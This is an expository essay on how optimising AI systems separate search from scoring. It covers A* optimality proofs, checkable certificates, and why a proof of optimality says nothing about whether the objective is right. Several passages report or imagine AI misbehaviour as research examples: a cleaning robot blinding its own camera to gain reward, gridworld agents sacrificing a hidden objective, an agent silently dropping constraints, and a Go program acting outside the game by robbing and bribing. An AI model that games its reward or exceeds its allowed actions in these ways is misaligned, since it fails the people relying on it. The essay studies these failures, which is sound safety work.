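# Search and scoring in optimising AI systems: what a proof of optimality leaves open

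## The parts of an optimiser: candidates, score and search

An optimising system is a program that compares possible answers to a problem and returns the one with the highest score. A navigation app compares routes by travel time, a chess program compares moves, and the training procedure for a neural network compares values for the network's numerical settings, of which there may be billions. Engineers can build and test the procedure that searches through the answers separately from the rule that scores them. For some problems, a computer can prove that no other answer scores higher than the one returned, but the proof takes the scoring rule as given and doesn't show whether a high score is worth having.

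*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. This definition, now standard in AI safety research, depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks are hard to classify because no engineer can point to a score inside them.

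A *candidate* is anything the system could return: a plan, a sentence, a proof, a program, or a policy (a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation). Let X be the set of all candidates. The *score* is a function s that gives each candidate a number and so ranks them, and the *search* is the procedure that looks for the candidate with the highest score. The problem is then to find

x* ∈ arg max s(x), over all x in X,

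which means an x* in X such that s(x*) ≥ s(x) for every other x in X. Engineers who talk of minimising a cost or a "loss" are solving the same problem with the sign reversed. Only the order of the scores matters here: doubling all of them, or adding 100 to each, leaves x* where it was.

Few searches examine every candidate in X. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes programs in which AI agents carry out research, and it writes their task as a maximisation of this kind over every course of action that the budget allows. There are far too many of these to enumerate, so each program samples some and keeps the best result it finds.

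The formula does not include what people want, so we need another function, the *intended value* V, which ranks candidates as the people concerned would want them ranked. V is something of an idealisation, because people disagree and change their minds. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a survey of methods for tuning image generators, points out that users may begin with half-formed preferences and revise them as they compare pictures. Even where V is stable, it is often impossible to write down or measure directly, so designers use a *proxy*, a score that takes the place of the intended value.

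### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building by one of three routes. Route A takes 4 minutes, but the robot breaks a vase on the way. Route B takes 6 minutes and route C takes 9, both without damage. The robot's designer thought only about speed, so the score is minus the number of minutes. The people in the building also care about the vase, and to them breaking it is as bad as a 20-minute delay. Their intended value is therefore minus the number of minutes, with another 20 subtracted if the vase breaks.

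| Route | Minutes | Vase | Score s | Intended value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | broken | −4 | −24 |
| B | 6 | intact | −6 | −6 |
| C | 9 | intact | −9 | −9 |

A perfect search returns A, which has the best score but by far the worst intended value. A search that overlooks A returns B, the route the people in the building would have picked. The weaker search returned B only by luck, because it had no information about the vase. If it had overlooked B instead, it would have returned A, just as the perfect search did.

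A *scoring error* occurs when the score ranks a worse candidate above a better one. Here the score ranks A above B and C, although both are better routes, and puts only B and C in the right order. A *search error* occurs when the search misses a candidate that is better than the one it returns and also has a higher score. If the search missed both A and B and returned C, that would be a search error, because B is a better route than C and scores higher. Missing only A would not be a search error, because the search would return B, which is a better route than A despite its lower score.

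The penalty for the vase need not be exactly 20. With a penalty of p, route A scores −4 − p and route B scores −6, so B wins whenever p is greater than 2. A designer who remembers the vase can misjudge the penalty widely and still get route B. Side effects that nobody thought to penalise are harder to handle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a robot that moves a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance.

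Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the same structure experimentally. They built small grid-shaped environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a "performance function" that it does not, which correspond to s and V. In one environment, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in the way. The short path pushes the box into a position from which the agent cannot move it back, and the hidden function subtracts 5 points for a box against a wall or 10 for a box in a corner. The researchers ran two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on all the environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden function wherever it differed from the visible one. Leike and colleagues grant that this can seem unfair to the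 agent, which cannot observe the function used to judge it, but they answer that real deployments are likely to put agents in the same position.

### Forecasting an outcome and valuing it

A planner does not usually score an action as such. It forecasts what the action would lead to, and scores the forecast. If m(x) is the outcome that the system forecasts for candidate x, and u is the function that puts a value on outcomes, then

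s(x) = u(m(x)),

and a scoring error can enter through m or through u. A *prediction error* is a scoring error that arises because the system wrongly forecasts what a candidate would lead to. A *specification error* is a scoring error that remains when the system forecasts outcomes correctly, because it values them wrongly. In principle there is a simple test: put the true outcome in place of m(x), score the candidates again, and see whether the wrong ranking survives.

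The parcel robot's failure comes from a specification error. The robot may correctly forecast that route A will break the vase, but its score has no term for vases. If a more careful designer subtracted 20 for a broken vase but the robot's camera couldn't detect glass, the robot would forecast that the vase will stay standing, compute −4 for route A, and still break the vase. A better camera would prevent this second failure but not the first, because the first robot's score would still leave out the vase.

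Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents along similar lines. With a wrong objective, they wrote, maximisation leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With a correct objective, the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, and harm comes from poor data or an overly simple model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions of their environment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat prediction and evaluation as separate stages for the same reason. They use "specification error" for a hazard that is missing from the reward, cost or constraint even though the physical forecast is accurate, and they note that a well-calibrated predictor does not correct a badly specified cost. They also warn that a collision alone does not show which stage failed first, and they leave the cause unresolved where the evidence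 cannot settle it.

Proposals for provably safe AI have the same division. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, which together would guarantee that the system satisfies the specification *with respect to* the model. The proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification or the model.

### Shannon's chess program

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described how a general-purpose computer might play chess and treated grading positions and looking ahead as separate jobs. He noted that perfect play is possible in principle, because every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a machine could find out which by following all lines of play to the end. But he estimated that, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position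 and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10^120 variations. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon proposed an approximate evaluation function, f(P), which scores a chess position P by adding up points for each side and subtracting Black's total from White's. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. A pawn loses half a point for each of three weaknesses: being doubled, backward or isolated. Each legal move available to a player adds a tenth of a point. The king is worth 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon described the coefficients for weak pawns and mobility as his own rough estimate, and said a full formula would need many more terms.

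The look-ahead is a separate calculation. The machine lists its moves, lists the opponent's replies to each, and applies f to the resulting positions. It picks the move whose smallest value is largest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that makes f smallest. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves, and the worst replies to them leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. His outline uses a separate program for each part. T7 lists the legal moves, which are the candidates, T8 computes the score, f(P), and a master program, T9, carries out the search by maximising and minimising.

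The separation is practical, but the parts still affect each other. Shannon saw that f gives nonsense in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead. He kept the formula and extended the look-ahead until the position settled down. More search can make up for a crude score in chess because checkmate is a sharply defined goal that lies somewhere along the lines the machine is exploring. More search would not help the parcel robot in this way, because examining more routes would not reveal the price of the vase.

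### One search, many scores

Shannon also observed that changing a few coefficients in f would change the machine's "style". Large penalties for positional weaknesses would produce a positional player without changing the master program. Later researchers made reusing the same program for different purposes an aim in itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of possible solutions. They described the General Problem Solver, an early program, as an attempt to separate general problem-solving machinery from the demands of any one task.

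The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is an example of this arrangement. It uses a network trained to predict what a camera will see after a robot arm makes a given movement. The training used under 62 hours of video and no labels for tasks, rewards or success, so the network holds no information about which outcomes are desirable. Somebody supplies that information only at planning time, as a picture of the goal. The score is how close the predicted scene is to the goal picture, after the network has turned both into lists of numbers. The search is the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences of movements, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples again from around those, and repeats. The arm then makes the first movement and plans again. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the planner used three goal pictures in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 time steps. Each new picture changed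 the score but not the predictor or the search. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) has the same layout, with a fixed predictor and the same search method.

*SCOPE* (2026) takes the idea further, on problems where the true objective is hidden and the system can only test individual candidates against it. The system writes many artificial objectives and runs the same fixed search on each. Two of these objectives can give the same candidate very different scores and both be useful, provided each leads the search to a different promising region. A score can evidently guide a search well without accurately measuring anything.

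### Where scores come from

Shannon and the designer of the parcel robot both wrote their scores by hand. Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the score's coefficients based on the results of games, though he thought the methods available then were not very practical.

Developers have since often used learning to produce scores, particularly for qualities that are hard to put into a formula. For example, people compare or rate pictures, and developers fit a "reward model" that predicts their judgements and can then grade millions of new pictures. Such a model reflects the people who gave the judgements and the criteria they applied. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* notes that approval from a general group of participants does not show that an individual user, or a professional with technical requirements, would be satisfied. The term "specification error" fits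 learned scores a little awkwardly. If a reward model misjudges what its raters would have said about a new picture, this counts as a specification error because no forecast of the future was wrong, even though the designers asked for the right thing and the learning failed.

A score can also come from running or inspecting the candidate. Among the ten systems Akhbari compares, AlphaEvolve evolves programs and grades them with evaluation code that the user supplies. MetaGPT writes software and runs tests on it. Glia designs rules for scheduling requests to a language model, and a simulator reports the average time to complete a request. AI Scientist-v2, which writes whole research papers, combines programmed checks with a language model's judgement.

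The score may be a proxy for the intended value, and the search can then find candidates that do well on the proxy but poorly on the intended value. *Overoptimisation* is the range in which further gains in the proxy come with losses in intended value. *Janus* (2026) gives an example from protein design, where the aim was a brightly fluorescent protein and the proxy was the score from a model trained on variants close to the natural protein. As the search moved away from those variants, the proxy score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

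*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. It could earn the reward by switching off its own vision. They list this separately from side effects such as the broken vase, where the robot does the intended job but causes damage along the way. A parcel robot that stopped its own clock would also be hacking its reward.

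A better search and a more exploitable score can look alike from the outside, since both raise the number. Akhbari points out that the same agents with the same tools will score higher if they make many attempts and submit the best one, and that a leaderboard cannot show whether a gain came from the search or the evaluator.

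## What a proof of optimal search establishes

Planning programs search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The cost, measured in minutes or money for example, is the score with its sign reversed. A standard method is A* ("A star"), from *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968). A* comes with a proof that it returns a lowest-cost plan, even though it usually leaves many plans unexamined.

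### How A* searches

Suppose the parcel robot has to get from the mail room to an office. Route A takes 1 minute to a gallery and 3 more to the office, route B takes 2 minutes to a corridor and 4 more, and route C takes 5 minutes to a yard and 4 more. The vase stands between the gallery and the office.

For each place n that it has found, A* keeps two numbers. The first, g(n), is the lowest cost of any route to n found so far. The second, h(n), is an estimate of the remaining cost, and programmers call the function h a *heuristic*. The sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n) estimates the cost of the best complete plan through n. For road maps, Hart and his co-authors suggested using the straight-line distance to the goal as h, because no road can be shorter. The robot can divide that distance by its top speed. Suppose this gives 3 minutes from the mail room, 2 from the gallery, 3 from the corridor, 3 from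 the yard and 0 from the office.

A* then works as follows:

1. Put the starting place on a list of "open" places, with g = 0.
2. Take the open place with the lowest f, preferring the goal if there is a tie. If it is the goal, stop and return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise mark the place "closed" and compute g and f for every place one move away. Put new places on the open list. If the move gives a cheaper way to a place found earlier, record the lower cost, and reopen the place if it was closed.
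4. Go back to step 2.

The mail room has f = 0 + 3 = 3. When A* closes it, A* opens the gallery with f = 1 + 2 = 3, the corridor with f = 2 + 3 = 5 and the yard with f = 5 + 3 = 8. A* takes the gallery next and finds that this route reaches the office in 4 minutes. The office then has the lowest f, so A* takes it and returns route A. A* never works out how long routes B and C take, because their f values show that they take at least 5 and 8 minutes.

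### Why the returned plan is a cheapest one

The proof assumes that a plan exists, that h never exceeds the true remaining cost, and that every move costs at least some fixed δ > 0. Let P be a cheapest plan and C* its cost.

Until A* stops, the open list contains a place on P that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost. At first, this is the starting place. Later, let m be the last closed place along P that A* has reached at its lowest possible cost, and let n be the next place on P. When A* closed m at that cost, it also computed a cost for n. Since P is a lowest-cost plan, going through m is a lowest-cost way to reach n, so A* has the lowest possible cost for n too. And n must be open, because if it were closed, m would not be the last such place.

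Because h(n) is no more than the true cost from n to the goal, f(n) ≤ C*. Suppose that A* took the goal from the open list at a cost greater than C*. The remaining cost at the goal is zero, so the goal's f would equal that cost and exceed C*. But n was on the list with a lower f, so A* would have taken n first. A* therefore can't return a plan that costs more than C*. It also can't run forever, because any place more than C*/δ moves from the start has an f above C*, so A* never takes it from the list. A* can reopen each nearer place only a finite number of times.

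A single overestimate can break the guarantee. If h were 6 at the gallery, the gallery's f would be 7, so A* would go to the corridor first, reach the office at a cost of 6, and return route B.

The word "optimal" has a second meaning in this literature. *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* (1972), by the same three authors, restates their two results separately. A* finds a cheapest path if its heuristic never overestimates. They used "optimal" to describe how few places A* has to expand, and their proof of that needed a further assumption about the heuristic.

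The lower bounds allow A* to ignore most plans. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) points out that the best candidate within a system's reach may not be the best overall. Showing that it is requires showing either that the system can reach a best candidate or that nothing outside its reach could be better. For many searches, neither can be shown. Shu ran several search methods on 270 artificial problems with 101 candidates each. Three that stayed in their starting region reached the neighbourhood of the true optimum in only about a fifth of their runs.

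### Proofs about algorithms, programs and single answers

The proof above concerns an algorithm, and a programmer can make mistakes when implementing a correct algorithm. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from LEDA, a widely used software library. One of its programs tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, using a method that mathematicians had proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent in a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it without crossing lines. The developers took some days to find the bug. In another example, version 4.2 of Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, although no such x exists.

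One remedy is to prove the program itself correct with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof. Researchers have done this for an implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method that works like A* with h = 0 everywhere. Strictly speaking, such a proof also has to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor. It also needs a programming language with a precise mathematical definition, which many popular languages lack.

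McConnell and colleagues favour a different remedy, in which the program returns a *certificate* with each answer. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, tests whether the certificate proves the answer correct. As long as the checker is sound, it will not accept a wrong answer, even if the original program is full of bugs. An *optimality certificate* is a machine-checkable proof that no candidate has a better score than the one returned.

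Certificates are especially useful for claims of optimality. Anyone can test a plan by following it, but Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a bare answer of "optimal" gives the user nothing to inspect. Philipp found that clasp, an established solver, could report an optimum with cost (1, 2) when a solution with cost (1, −2) existed.

Checkers have bugs as well. Philipp found three checkers that accept false proofs, including one that accepts an unsupported final step. Researchers have therefore started to verify checkers, which is usually easier than verifying solvers. Rizkallah did this for shortest paths in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. Verifying a checker can still be a lot of work. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a verified checker for the claim that a planning problem involving time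 has no solution. The implementation and its proofs are 43,000 lines long, with 23,000 written by hand.

For shortest paths, the certificate can be a list of distances from the start. The start must have distance 0, and no place's distance may exceed a neighbour's distance plus the length of the move from that neighbour. These two conditions ensure that no listed distance is too high. The distances are exactly right if, in addition, all moves have positive length and every place other than the start has a neighbour for which the two amounts are equal. For the robot's building, the distances are mail room 0, gallery 1, corridor 2, yard 5 and office 4.

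### Certificates for plans

A list like this is impractical for most planning problems. With 100 facts that can each be true or false, there are 2^100 possible states, or more than 10^30. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed certificates that describe large sets of states compactly. They use the STRIPS format, in which a planning task has four parts:

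- **Variables** are facts that can be true or false. The parcel task has one for each of the five places where the robot might be, and one for the vase being broken. A state is the set of facts that are true.
- **Actions** have preconditions, facts that they make true, facts that they make false, and a cost. The move from the gallery to the office requires the robot to be in the gallery. It makes "in the office" and "vase broken" true and "in the gallery" false, and it costs 3.
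- The **initial state** has the robot in the mail room and the vase intact.
- The **goal** is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Here it contains only "in the office".

To show that a plan of cost B is optimal, the certificate must rule out every plan that costs less than B. It does this with an *invariant*, a condition on pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost of reaching it. The invariant has to hold for every pair that can arise at a cost below B, but it may hold for other pairs too. The certificate contains a formal proof of each of three lemmas:

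- **Initial state lemma:** the invariant holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if the invariant holds for (s, c), and an action leads from s to s′, then the invariant also holds for s′ at cost c plus the cost of the action.
- **Goal lemma:** if the invariant holds for a goal state at cost c, then c is at least B.

Suppose a plan costs less than B. The invariant holds before the plan's first action by the initial state lemma, and it still holds after each action by the inductivity lemma. It therefore holds for the goal state at the plan's total cost. The goal lemma then implies that this cost is at least B, which is a contradiction.

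Dold and colleagues write all this as *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients between variables that can only be 0 or 1. They write costs in binary, so in the parcel task three such variables stand for 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ minutes. The statement "if the robot is in the office, at least 4 minutes have passed" becomes

4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ + 4(1 − office) ≥ 4.

If the robot is elsewhere, office = 0 and the last term satisfies the inequality by itself. If the robot is in the office, the last term is 0 and the minutes must total at least 4. A proof combines such inequalities using a few fixed rules, such as adding multiples of them. Adding four times the inequality office ≥ 1 to the one above gives 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 4, which is the goal lemma for B = 4. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

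The planner can write most of the certificate while it searches. Dold and colleagues show how to make A* do this for two kinds of heuristic with "modest overhead", meaning that the running time grows by at most a constant factor, provided that producing the heuristic's own proofs also adds no more than a constant factor. The invariant covers the closed states at the costs A* found for them. For states still on the open list, the heuristic must supply a proof of its lower bound. The designers expect the format to suit other optimal planners but had not yet shown this. Oertel, whose thesis covers certificates of this type for many kinds of solver, notes that a solver can produce them without changing how it reasons internally. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* now gives a machine-checked proof that the planning certificates are sound, and also proves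 that a finished run of A* yields a valid certificate.

### A certificate for route A

The earlier A* run supplies the numbers for a small certificate with B = 4. We define the invariant to hold at each place once the robot has spent at least that place's threshold in minutes. For the closed places, the threshold is the travel time A* found for reaching them, which is 0 for the mail room and 1 for the gallery. The office, where A* stopped, gets 4. The corridor and the yard, which were still open, get 1, because the robot needs at least 3 more minutes from either and so can't finish in less than 4 once it has spent 1.

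The initial state lemma holds because the mail room's threshold is 0, and the goal lemma holds because the office's is 4. For the inductivity lemma, the checker has to go through the six moves:

| Move | Threshold before | Cost of move | Sum | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room to gallery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail room to corridor | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mail room to yard | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
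| Gallery to office | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Corridor to office | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Yard to office | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In each row the sum is at least as large as the threshold after the move, so the lemma holds and no route takes less than 4 minutes. The corridor's threshold could be higher, because the robot needs 2 minutes to get there, but this does not affect the proof. A separate program, the plan validator, confirms that route A reaches the office in 4 minutes, so route A is optimal.

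The task description includes the fact that route A breaks the vase. But this fact affects neither the costs nor the goal, and no step of the proof uses it.

### What the checker takes as given

The checker in this system receives the planning task, the validated cost of the plan and the certificate. It checks that the constraints match the task and that the three proofs are correct. It cannot compare the task with the building, so it must take every part of the task as given.

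| Input | In the parcel task | A mistake that the checker would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | the robot's place, the vase | no variable for a wet floor |
| Actions | six moves | a side door that nobody listed |
| Effects of actions | the last move of route A breaks the vase | the vase listed as staying intact |
| Initial state | robot in the mail room | the robot is really in the yard |
| Costs | minutes | no charge for the vase |
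| Goal | robot in the office | the parcel belongs in another office |

Wrong effects lead to prediction errors, and wrong costs or a wrong goal lead to specification errors. The unlisted side door is a separate problem. It might offer a 2-minute route, but the proof doesn't cover that route because it isn't among the candidates.

Suppose the designer now adds 20 to the cost of the move that breaks the vase. The move then costs 23, route A costs 24, and A* returns route B at a cost of 6. The old heuristic still works, since raising a cost can't turn a lower bound into an overestimate. A new certificate has B = 6 and thresholds of 0 for the mail room, 1 for the gallery, 2 for the corridor, 5 for the yard and 6 for the office. The moves into the office give sums of 24, 6 and 9, none of them below 6, and the moves out of the mail room meet their thresholds exactly. The checker accepts this certificate,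 as it accepted the first.

Or suppose the cost is the number of people the robot disturbs, which is 3 on each move of route A, 2 on each move of route B and 1 on each move of route C. The totals are 6, 4 and 2. The three lemmas hold again with B = 2 and thresholds of 2 for the office, 0 for the mail room and 1 for everywhere else, and route C is optimal.

Each of the three routes now has a valid proof of optimality. The proofs don't contradict each other because they use different cost functions, and none of them shows which cost function the designer should have used. The checker would reject a proof applied to the wrong cost function. For instance, once breaking the vase costs 20, route A has a validated cost of 24, and no valid certificate can show that every route costs at least 24.

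### Checking the encoding

A proof can also be valid for a problem that the user never posed. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored commands withdrawing earlier assumptions. If the only contradiction in the input came from a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still reported that there was no solution and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem as Sundance had read it. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original input itself and check the proof against it.

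The same concern arises when an AI agent rewrites a problem to make it easier to solve. An agent that accidentally drops a constraint may appear to have done well, because the new problem is easier. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for rewritten mixed-integer linear programs, which companies use for tasks such as scheduling and shipping. These programs have a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of their variables must be whole numbers. The checker takes the original model, the new model and a certificate. It accepts only if the certificate shows how to convert every feasible solution of either model into a feasible solution of the other that is no worse, which guarantees that the two models have the same optimal value.

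In the paper's small example, a network carries 0, 1 or 2 units through two links in a row. Opening the links costs 1 and 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. The original model decides on each link separately. The agent replaces these decisions with a single choice between opening both links for 3 and opening neither. This removes some solutions, such as opening only the first link and sending nothing, which costs 1, but that solution converts to opening neither link, which costs 0. Every solution of the new model converts back at the same cost, and in both models the best choice is to open both links and send 2 units, for a net cost of −1.

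Bai and colleagues tested RPX on the 240 problems of a standard benchmark collection, MIPLIB 2017, each paired with an AI agent's rewritten version. RPX certified all 240 pairs, with a median time of 0.312 seconds. In one pair, the agent had reduced the number of nonzero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and the check took about 10 seconds. RPX also rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates that the researchers made to test it. Nobody has yet formally verified RPX's code, so the evidence that it works comes from tests.

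RPX's criterion compares solutions by the objective in the models. If the objective in the parcel task is to minimise travel time, the criterion would allow an agent to delete routes B and C. This is because every route converts to route A, which takes no longer, and route A converts to itself. The smaller model has the same optimal value, 4 minutes, but lacks both routes that leave the vase intact.

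A person or a language model often writes the original model from a description in ordinary language. Bai and colleagues leave that translation to be validated separately. Philipp's project has a similar limit. AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs, which no human reviewed. The human was responsible for deciding what to build and checking that each specification matched what was intended. Philipp calls specifications "the remaining risk" and holds that nobody can prove them adequate. Even published standards can contain mistakes, and one formal definition that the project relied on had a misplaced parenthesis.

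## The argument that optimality leaves the objective open

Each of the parcel robot's three routes has a valid optimality certificate under one cost function or another. The same thing can happen in any optimising system, and the general argument is short:

1. A proof of optimality establishes that s(x*) ≥ s(x) for every x in X.
2. The truth of that statement depends on X and s alone.
3. X and s do not determine V.

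The proof therefore implies nothing about V(x*) without a further premise that links s to V.

Premise 1 is the definition of an optimality certificate, and premise 2 holds because V doesn't appear in the inequality. To see why premise 3 holds, suppose two buildings have the same rooms and travel times, with a vase in the same place. In one building people treasure the vase, and in the other they were about to throw it away. The certificate for route A is identical in both, yet A is the worst route in the first building and the best in the second. Whatever follows from the certificate alone must be true in both buildings, so the quality of route A can't follow from it. The same construction works for any score and any set of two or more candidates, because V might equal s or might rank x* last.

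Designers choose scores for a reason, so a designer's choice of score is some evidence about V. But that evidence comes from knowing something about the designer, and it would be just as strong without any proof about the search.

### A premise that is enough

Suppose that s and V differ by at most e on every candidate, and that the search returns a candidate x̂ whose score is within d of the highest. Let x° be the candidate with the highest intended value. Then

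V(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − e ≥ s(x°) − d − e ≥ V(x°) − 2e − d.

The first inequality holds because s(x̂) is at most e above the intended value of x̂. The second holds because no candidate scores more than d above x̂, and the last holds because s(x°) is at most e below the intended value of x°. So the intended value of x̂ is at most 2e + d below that of the best candidate.

A certificate of optimality shows that d, the search's shortfall, is zero, but it doesn't change e, the score's error. It therefore helps more when the possible shortfall is large compared with the error. Suppose a delivery firm's score is within €100 of what the firm cares about, and its search might fall short by €5,000. A certificate then cuts the possible loss from €5,200 to €200. If the score is only within €5,000 and the search might fall short by €100, a certificate cuts the possible loss from €10,100 to €10,000.

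Without further assumptions, 2e + d is the best possible bound. Suppose the best candidate has an intended value of 10 and another has 10 − 2e − d. If the score is e too low for the first and e too high for the second, their scores are 10 − e and 10 − e − d. A search that falls short of the top score by d can return the second candidate, which loses exactly 2e + d of intended value.

The bound assumes that s and V use the same units, so a designer should first rescale s to be as close to V as possible, then measure e and d on the new scale.

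The premise is sufficient, but it isn't necessary. For the parcel robot e is 20, because of route A, so the bound allows a loss of 40 minutes. The actual loss is 18, as we can see by splitting it up exactly:

V(x°) − V(x̂) = [V(x°) − s(x°)] + [s(x°) − s(x̂)] + [s(x̂) − V(x̂)].

If B is the best route and A is the one returned, this is 0 − 2 + 20 = 18. The formula includes scoring errors only for the best candidate and the returned one. If the designer penalised the broken vase by 3 instead of 20, e would still be 17, but the robot would take route B and lose nothing.

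### A thousand candidates

A designer might settle for a high correlation between s and V on a sample, rather than requiring s to be accurate on every candidate. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line.

Take 1,000 candidates, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and let each one's intended value be its number. The score equals the intended value for all of them except candidate 1, the worst, which gets a score of 1,001. The scores then run from 2 to 1,001, so they have the same spread as the intended values. For both, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 83,333,250. The products of the two deviations add up to 499,500 less than that, which gives a correlation of

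82,833,750 / 83,333,250 ≈ 0.994.

The score also puts 499 of every 500 pairs of candidates in the right order, and its average error is 1 on a scale of 1,000. Yet a perfect search using this score returns candidate 1, which is the worst candidate.

Testing would probably not have warned the designer. A check of 50 randomly chosen candidates has a 95% chance of missing candidate 1, in which case the score and the intended value agree perfectly on all 50. Correlation gives every candidate equal weight, but the search selects the candidate with the highest score, and overrated candidates are more likely than others to have it.

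The example is contrived. It shows that correlation alone guarantees nothing, but not how often real scores have a candidate like this one. Sharper theorems do exist for particular classes of proxy.

### Wiener's warning and the Outcome Pump

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

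One of Wiener's examples was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a future war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. A more ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also recalled stories in which magic grants exactly what was asked for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when a factory machine kills his son.

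This argument does not require perfect search. Wiener thought that a complete theory of play was realistic only for games as small as ticktacktoe, and that chess, war and business have no such theory. He worried about speed. People who can examine x̂ before it takes effect can judge V(x̂) for themselves, whatever its score, but a fast machine may act before anyone has looked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, imagined a nearly perfect search in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). His "Outcome Pump" contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user enters a function that sets the probability of a reset for each possible future, so futures with a low chance of a reset become far more likely. The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The pump doesn't take instructions in English,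 so the user holds up a photograph to identify the mother's body and makes a reset less likely the further the body is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls the mother's body into the air.

The pump also has a "Regret Button", and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. A burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother would have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

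The Outcome Pump selects among futures that actually happen, so it makes no forecasts and can't make a prediction error. Every disaster in the story therefore comes from a specification error. The Regret Button fails in the same way, because the function penalises pressing the button rather than the regret.

Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer rejects blowing up the building because they foresee that the mother would die, not because they have a stored rule against it. Nobody could write down such a judgement in advance for every possible future. This conclusion is much stronger than the argument about certificates, and it depends on how large X is. The pump's candidates include every physically possible future, whereas the parcel robot had three routes, and one rough number for the vase was enough to pick the right one.

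### Goals that are fully formal

The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so a chess program's objective leaves nothing open for a player who wants only to win within the rules. For that player, V equals s and e is zero, so a proof that a move forces checkmate shows that the move achieves everything the player wants.

But "this player wants only to win" is a premise linking s to V, and it is a fact about the player, not a rule of chess. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an adult playing a young child may prefer to let the child win, or may feel obliged to leave the board for something more important. The rules and the proof that a certain move wins are still the same in these games.

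A formal goal also needs a formal set of candidates. A program that can output only legal moves cannot cheat. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can act outside the game and could rob a bank and bribe its human opponent. Real systems already reach goals by routes that nobody meant to include. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from the kind that exploits glitches or omissions in the environment. It treats the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment's constraints together specify the task.

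### Would an intelligent optimiser know what people meant?

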